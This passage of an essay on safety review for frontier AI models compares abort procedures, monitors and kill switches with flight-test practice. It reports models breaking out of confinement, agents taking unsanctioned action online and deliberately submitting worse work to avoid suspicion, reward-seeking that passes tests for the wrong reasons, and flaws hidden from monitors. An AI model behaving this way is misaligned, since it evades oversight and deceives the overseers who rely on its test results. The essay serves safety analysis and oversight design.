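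Most of these stops came after something had gone wrong in public or on somebody else's systems. But in August, OpenAI paused some Astra workloads when the model might have reached a capability threshold. Stops like this are more useful because they can come before any harm.

### What happens before a stop

After an AI agent takes a harmful action, a monitor has to detect the problem, a person or program has to decide what to do, and the shutdown has to take effect. The agent can do a lot in that time.

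Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's March 2026 description of a system that monitored about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and took about 30 minutes to review it. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions before the review, and twenty such agents working in parallel would take 3,600.

Review after the session ends can be much slower. At the same pace, an agent in an eight-hour session would take 2,880 actions before the review began. Such a review can still find a bad change and let people reverse it, but it can't be part of an abort because the session is already over.

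OpenAI seems to have become faster since March, as the September alert came within 15 minutes. Applying the same assumed pace to that incident shows where the time went:

| Stage | Time | Actions at one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | 15 minutes | 90 |
| A person acknowledges it | 3 minutes | 18 |
| The run finally ends | 150 minutes | 900 |
| Total | 168 minutes | 1,008 |

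Even an instant alert would have prevented only 90 of the 1,008 actions, whereas a working shutdown would have prevented 900. A company that wants to reduce the delay should therefore time every stage in its rehearsals, since monitoring may not be the slowest one.

Carlucci and colleagues describe two general ways an order to shut down an agent can come too late. The warning may sit in a queue or get lost before it reaches the person who needs it. Or that person may recognise the danger immediately but have to wait for the organisation's own procedure, such as getting a manager's consent. A company can fix the second problem at no cost by letting the person on duty act alone. Carlucci and colleagues also suggest that companies report the usual time from alert to intervention, at least to an auditor. A review board could set a maximum for this time in each approval.

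The delay also determines where the limit should be. If vibration in the fighter's wing can double in two seconds and the crew needs two seconds to react, the limit has to be below half the dangerous level. The equivalent for an AI agent is to stop it when it tries to reach forbidden code, even if the lock holds.

Some actions are too dangerous to check only after they happen, even if the delay is short. An engineer can undo a change to a copy of the code, but nobody can take back a message to an outsider or a published password. It would be sensible to let agents take reversible actions freely and make them wait for a check before anything irreversible. Suppose an agent acts every 10 seconds, one action in 100 is irreversible, and each check takes 30 seconds. The checks would add about 14 minutes, or 3%, to an eight-hour session. Saving time this way depends on sorting actions correctly,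 which is easy for sending an email and harder for a change to code that other programs will use.

Carlucci and colleagues include a version of this in their generic company, where an automatic classifier can block individual actions when an agent works with little supervision. Blocking an action is less drastic than ending a session, and people are more likely to accept it.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

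A program is better at calling a stop when the limit is clear, such as a ban on connecting to unapproved addresses. It can react in a fraction of a second, without a person's reluctance to annoy a colleague. People are better at judging vague conditions, such as whether a model's explanations have become evasive. They can also call a stop for a reason that nobody wrote down.

Automatic stops fail too, as OpenAI's did. One remedy is to make the run depend on a permission that the monitoring system has to renew every minute or so. If the monitor raises an alarm or breaks down, it stops renewing the permission and the run ends. Most equipment faults then cause an unnecessary stop instead of preventing a necessary one. The duty engineer should still have a separate way to cut the power or the network connection, and should use it if the run hasn't ended within a fixed time, perhaps two minutes.

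Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers are pushing for AI kill switches. A law that only required a company to have one would not have changed what happened on 20 September, because OpenAI had an automatic shutdown. A requirement to test the switch on live systems every month and report the results would be more useful.

The main objection to automatic stops is the number of false alarms. In the write-access trial, 20 engineers run 2,800 sessions in 14 days. At 100 actions per session, the monitor checks 280,000 actions. A monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless action in 1,000 would raise 280 false alarms, or 20 a day. If the model attempts a single harmful change during the trial, at most one alarm in 281 will be real.

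People who see 280 false alarms will probably stop paying attention before a real one comes. Managers may also raise the monitor's threshold to reduce the number of alarms. Carlucci and colleagues cite figures from early 2026 that show how limited human attention is. Anthropic's staff reviewed roughly 30 summaries of monitored activity a week, and OpenAI's system escalated about 1,000 moderately severe cases in five months, or about seven a day. A small team can carefully examine seven cases a day, but not 20 from every trial in the company.

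A second automatic check can reduce the number of false stops. If it clears 95% of the false alarms, the trial would have 14 false stops, or one a day. But the second check will also clear some real dangers by mistake. If each check catches 90% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 81% of harmful actions would lead to a stop. Whether that is acceptable depends on the worst outcome, so the review board should see both figures when it rates the risk.

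The time lost to a false alarm also varies greatly with what it stops. If each of the 280 alarms held up one engineer for 15 minutes, the trial would lose 70 hours out of about 2,240, or 3%. That loss is small for a trial meant to find out how the model behaves, and accepting it may be simpler than adding a check that misses more real problems.

Stopping a large training run costs more. Suppose the run uses 50,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. A two-hour stop then costs $300,000, or less if the company has other work for the chips. If a model that had escaped its sandbox could do $100 million of damage in that time, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.3%, so it would be justified even with 300 false alarms for every real one.

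A duty engineer doing this calculation at three in the morning can't estimate the damage confidently, but does know that a false alarm will cost the company $300,000 and that colleagues will ask why it happened. That is a strong reason to do the calculation beforehand and write down the limit. It is also why the Flight Test Safety Committee insists that nobody be penalized for calling an unnecessary abort.

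The committee wants an independent safety officer who reports to senior management and has the authority to stop testing. An AI company could give that officer the record of false alarms. If the number of alarms fell after someone raised a threshold, the officer could ask whether the model had improved or the monitor had become less sensitive. Raising a threshold should require approval in any case, because it weakens a precaution in the safety plan.

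### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most monitors check what a model writes and does. Interpretability researchers study the numbers that pass through a model as it runs to try to learn what it is computing. A monitor based on their methods might detect that a model was planning something harmful before it acted, which would shorten the delay more than any faster review of its actions could.

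These monitors don't yet seem reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Researchers can interpret only part of what a large model computes, so the monitors could miss a harmful plan in the rest.

A company therefore shouldn't relax a sandbox or drop a human review because an interpretability monitor has found nothing, particularly as there may be failures that no monitor recognises. But if the rate of false alarms is tolerable, it could let an alarm from the monitor suspend a session until someone has investigated, because even an unreliable instrument can give a good reason to stop. At Edwards, an engineer who sees an alarming reading from a sensor with a history of faults calls the abort first and checks the sensor afterwards.

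## Judging whether review can limit hazards nobody has foreseen

Hazard forms, risk ratings and abort limits all start from someone's idea of what could go wrong. The form for the write-access trial lists six causes, but the hazard might arise from a seventh that nobody at the company has thought of. An unfamiliar kind of system could have many unforeseen causes, and it is fair to doubt that a review board can do much about them.

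### The sceptical argument

The doubt rests on three premises:

1. A review can limit a hazard only if somebody has listed it beforehand or can detect it in time to prevent the harm.
2. Nobody can trust a list of hazards to be nearly complete without long experience of similar systems or a theory of how they fail.
3. Frontier AI developers have too little of either.

If all three are true, a board can't trust its list of hazards for a frontier model to be complete. The board's only protection against the missing hazards is to detect them in time, which is hard when people don't know what to look for.

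The claim that a trustworthy list of hazards needs experience or theory fits flight testing well. Under the Air Force Test Center policy, a test in a riskier class need not count as elevated risk if analysis clearly predicts, for example, a comfortable margin against flutter, especially when earlier tests have validated the model behind the analysis. But even experienced people leave hazards out. SpaceShipTwo's hazard analysis assumed that pilots would not make mistakes, although it was well known that they do.

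AI developers know least about loss of control, which has no past catastrophes to study, and more about ordinary misbehaviour, including the two faults that Anthropic had described before its models broke into outside systems. But experience with one model may not apply to the next, and even a systematic search such as STPA doesn't show analysts what they missed.

The premise about listing and detecting hazards is the weakest. Honda's engineers keep bystanders far from their electric aircraft in case a rotor blade comes off. That distance would also protect bystanders from an explosion that no engineer had listed. A review can therefore limit the harm from an unknown hazard by limiting what the hazard can reach.

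### The flight test reply

Flight testers don't assume their hazard lists are complete. When the Center's reviewers rate a test as a whole, they must consider its complexity, their own experience of similar tests and the potential for "unknown unknowns". The team guards against surprises by building up in small steps, stopping when results differ from predictions, and flying where a crash would hurt few people.

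The crew of the modified fighter can slow down without knowing why the wing is shaking, but they need a reading that differs from the prediction and enough time to act. The test should be flown over an empty range so that the wreckage at least lands away from people if the crew can't act in time.

This reply to the sceptic depends on four conditions:

- Small steps in the test bring small changes in what the system does.
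- The system behaves in tests as it will in real use.
- Trouble shows before it does serious harm.
- When something fails, the damage stays within the test area.

Aircraft meet these conditions often enough to make flight testing workable, but not always. Gulfstream's jet, for example, went from its pitch limit to a stall in a tenth of a second. Frontier models have recently violated each condition.

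### Whether small steps bring small changes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into it without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run.

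*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test network with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

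The conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that all three models had their cyber safeguards disabled, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a customer could do to a well-defended company. It is more useful for comparing the models, since all three ran without safeguards.

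The scoring exaggerates the jump from no successes to nothing but successes, because it counts a run only if the model completes every step. Suppose an attack has 30 steps in a row and the model gets one chance at each. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete 4% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete 74%, so a fairly small improvement in reliability can look like a new ability.

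Tests with graded difficulty show a large but less dramatic change between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category.

An earlier result on an easier network had the same pattern. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16 and never finished.

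OpenAI also had some warning, since it was already unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra almost four months before the institute published its result. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are finished models from different generations, so the step between them was probably large. Testing the checkpoints in between might have shown a more gradual rise.

With this evidence, the condition partly holds. A board can see a change coming if it asks how many steps a model completed as well as how often it finished. But it is still hard to forecast when the model will cross the threshold. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the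 second about 5.9-fold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed these projections. The institute itself calls such measures inexact predictors.

Even a later version of the same model can gain capabilities that call for another review. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the institute received a newer checkpoint, which became the first to complete both of the institute's test networks. A company that classed the extra training between those checkpoints as a minor change would have skipped the review of the newer one.

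Harm can also rise as suddenly as the score. An intruder who completes 22 of 32 steps may do little damage, but completing all 32 gives them control of the network. A board should therefore set its limit well below the point at which a model succeeds, as flight testers set theirs below the speed at which a wing breaks.

### Whether tests represent real use

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and its training may have given it a reason to behave differently when it is being tested.

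Reinforcement learning may teach a model to do what its developers want, or it may teach the model to predict what its automated grader will reward and do that instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behavior reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

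The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took a checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and fine-tuned two copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

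| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Its 87% rate was also close to its rate before the researchers changed its beliefs.

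These figures don't show how often today's products lie, because the training run included no safety training, o3 is several generations old, and the size of the trend varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because guessing what the grader will reward scores well almost everywhere.

This makes a good score much less informative to a review board. Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a reward-seeker. A well-behaved model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a reward-seeker would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the board's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If a reward-seeker would also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%, no matter how long the tests took.

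Models can also recognise the tests for reward-seeking. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model decided to follow the user because it thought graders would reward that, and another called the grader's stated preference a trap. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. The researchers had expected this, so they trained the beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt.

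Scores on skill tests can mislead too. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Decoder, a news site, reports that all five frontier models in an AI Security Institute study tried to get around the rules of hacking tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. If evaluators count those runs as honest successes, they will overestimate the models' skill at the intended task.

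Training away the bad behaviour that a test reveals may not help much, and could leave the company with a model that has learned more about the test. According to Højmark and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that their alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

A board can still ask for better evidence. The company could repeat the two-copy experiment on the model it wants approved. It could also compare the model's behavior in tests with logs of staff using it for ordinary work, which looks less like a test, and treat any clear difference as an unexpected test event. But those logs exist only after staff have started using the model, so the board has the least evidence when internal use begins. That is a good reason to keep initial use small.

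### Whether trouble shows before the harm

A structural problem often first appears as a vibration too weak to break anything. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that tries something forbidden and fails, or does it where nobody can get hurt. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Reviewers who knew this could restrict the model's access to shared software before it carried out such an attack outside a simulation.

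The institute's own tests that summer went less well. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes its technical paper on AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. The institute found 19 instances across 122 evaluation attempts. The agents' attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. The activity went on for four days, so the lack of known harm was probably due more to those failures than to fast detection.

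In the Hugging Face breach, agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models the following week. A victim's announcement can help other victims, but it can't serve as a warning because it comes after the breach.

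More capable models are likely to produce fewer visible failures. An agent that fails to get past a lock 20 times leaves 20 records of failure, while a better agent may get through the first time. A rule that requires a stop whenever results depart from the prediction also won't catch a model that deliberately hides a flaw in its code, because the model is trying to match the prediction. Faster monitoring doesn't help if there is no visible sign of a problem.

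This condition therefore holds best for clumsy, frequent misbehaviour, which is a large part of what companies see today, and worst for deception and theft of the weights. Even a visible warning is useful only if somebody interprets it correctly, and Gulfstream's engineers twice attributed a wing stall to other causes.

### Whether the damage stays in the test area

Where applicable, a safety plan at the Air Force Test Center describes the test's footprint, which is the area that the aircraft or its debris might reach, and explains how engineers calculated it. The calculation depends mainly on speed, height and wind, and doesn't depend on why the aircraft broke up, so keeping people out of the footprint protects the public even from failures that nobody has imagined.

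A model with an internet connection has no footprint of this kind. The AI Security Institute's July tests had none by design. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. When the institute detected the problem, it declared an incident and ended the tests. By contrast, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic mistakenly believed that the models were confined.

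A company can do more to satisfy this condition than any of the other three. An engineer can disconnect a cable without knowing how neural networks fail. Software barriers deserve less trust after the Zero Energy result, because a model that can break into a hardened network may also be able to break out of one. The company should test the most dangerous skills on machines with no physical connection to anything else.

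An isolated model can't reach the internet, so it can't do much of the work that the company wants to test. Isolation is also incomplete, because the model's work has to leave the test area eventually to be useful. People read what the model writes and take some of it with them, including code that they then install elsewhere.

### Limiting what an unforeseen failure can reach

Even when the board can't predict how a model will fail, it can limit exposure, meaning how much the model could damage. It can limit the number of users, the model's permissions, and the length of the trial, and decide whether the model can reach weights or training systems.

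The write-access trial has all four:

| What the board limits | Limit in the trial | Harm this restricts | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 engineers | The number of people a faulty answer can mislead | One engineer passes on a dangerous answer |
| Permissions | Three internal tools | Direct damage to other software | Somebody copies flawed code into another program |
| Duration | 14 days | The number of chances to fail | A failure that needs only one chance |
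| Weights and training systems | No access | Theft of the weights and tampering with later models | The access controls fail |

Suppose that some unknown fault makes the model damage a tool at some average rate per session. The trial has 2,800 sessions. If the company instead let 2,000 engineers each run ten sessions a day for a year of 230 working days, there would be 4.6 million. The expected number of failures in the trial is therefore about 1,600 times smaller, whatever the fault is and however often it occurs. If rebuilding all three tools would cost $300,000, the company can lose at most that much from damage that stays inside them.

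Now suppose a different unknown fault would make the model leak its weights once in a million sessions if it could reach them, and that a leak would cost $10 billion. Limiting the trial to 2,800 sessions reduces the chance of a leak to 0.28% and the expected loss to $28 million, but a leak would still cost $10 billion, and the hazard still rates HIGH on the Air Force's matrix. Only the block on access to the weights caps this harm, so a board should want much more evidence that the block works than that the trial is short.

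Exposure limits are worth having even when they don't change a hazard's rating. The Center reminds its reviewers that a precaution that cuts possible damage from $2 million to $1 million reduces the real risk, even though the hazard may stay in the same cell of the matrix.

Limits on exposure also have drawbacks. A short trial produces little evidence, because it takes a very large number of clean sessions to support a low failure rate. Some failures may appear only when thousands of agents work at once, or after months of small exceptions to the rules, and a trial with 20 engineers will miss them. The company also earns its money from exposure, so somebody will always have a reason to raise the limits.

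Waiting periods also limit exposure. A new model that can't work on its successor for 14 days can't damage it during those days, even by a method nobody has imagined.

### How much understanding a board needs

O'Connor would probably say that the sceptic describes a temporary problem. He wrote that complexity is "not an impenetrable barrier to understanding", and medicine supports him in a way he didn't spell out. Drug developers often can't predict from chemistry alone what a new compound will do to people, so they start with low doses in a few volunteers and widen the trial as results come in. Limiting exposure let medical researchers make progress before they had good theories. But a bad drug harms the people who take it, while a model can harm people who have never used it. Frontier models also change every few months, unlike the human body.

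Amodei thinks the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risks can never reach zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

Amodei is surely right that choices change the risk. A model without access to the weights is safer than the same model with access. But whether anyone can tell when the risk has become very small is a separate question, and a board needs to be able to tell before it can rely on his claim. Amodei also runs a company that depends on being able to continue developing AI, so outsiders have reason to ask for the evidence.

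Lifland and the AI Futures Project think it would take many years to make the risk that small. They doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people. Their view allows for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, though Lifland calls those plans nebulous.

Lifland's standard is right for a decision to build such a system, because the people deciding may not get a second chance. For a two-week trial on three internal tools, the board has to show only that the worst credible failure would be tolerable, and it can do that while researchers still disagree about larger questions. But each approved step leads to the next, and a company could pass 50 modest reviews and end up with a model that no limit on exposure can contain. The board should therefore name in advance the capabilities beyond which limiting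 exposure is no longer an adequate argument and Lifland's standard applies.

Meeting it would probably require a high-assurance safety case, one that makes it nearly certain that nobody has missed a significant risk. Greenblatt, a researcher who works on controlling untrusted models, doubted in 2025 that AI companies would produce one. According to Mylius, his reasons were that it is hard to make a company's security good enough and to deal with scheming, in which a model hides aims of its own. The events of 2026 give no cause to dismiss either reason. OpenAI's improved security failed within weeks, and the evidence on reward-seeking shows how a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons.

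Mylius replies that a systematic hazard analysis is still worth doing, because a company that goes ahead without high assurance will at least better understand the risk it is taking. This modest defence of review is probably the right one. It also means that a board that approves a model after limiting its exposure should record that limit as the basis for approval, rather than claim to have found the model safe.

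### Approval and false confidence

A review could make matters worse if people relax because of it. Engineers who know that a board has approved a trial may watch the monitors less closely, and managers may answer critics by pointing to the approval. SpaceShipTwo had a federal permit when it broke up. The Air Force Test Center warns against assuming that an approved test is safe, which suggests that its own staff are tempted to assume so.

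The longer a hazard form is, the more easily readers forget that it may omit the cause that matters, because a form with six causes, six precautions and four corrective actions looks thorough. If the board also gives the hazard a numerical probability, people across the company may repeat the number without the doubts that came with it.

Defenders of review can reply that a company without a written analysis is just as ignorant and has no record of what it doesn't know. When Carlucci and colleagues examined their generic AI company, they checked each condition its safety arrangements depended on against the available evidence and marked it as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each unknown became a specific item for the company to disclose, which turned a vague worry about oversight into questions a company can answer, such as who has the authority to pause a model.

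The reply works only for questions somebody has thought to ask, because a hazard nobody has imagined doesn't get a row marked "unknown". A company can still estimate how many rows are missing by having two teams search for hazards separately. Suppose one team lists 30 hazards and the other lists 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 40, and the combined list of 36 is missing about four. If the lists shared only eight hazards, the estimated total would be 90, and the combined list of 46 would be missing 44.

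Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For hazards, the estimate is likely to be too low, because hazards that are hard for one team to imagine are also hard for the other. But a board that learns that at least 44 hazards are probably missing will not treat the list as complete, and can reduce the number of users or permissions before it signs.

The company can also track how often its reviews miss hazards. The Air Force Test Center's archive of lessons is supposed to include unexpected hazards, how well the precautions worked and what the safety review added. An AI company that kept such an archive could count the incidents that had not appeared on a hazard form beforehand. If 8 of last year's 20 incidents had not, the chair should put that figure at the top of the next approval so that the signer sees it. If the figure has not improved a year later,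 longer forms are unlikely to help, and the company should limit what its new models can damage.
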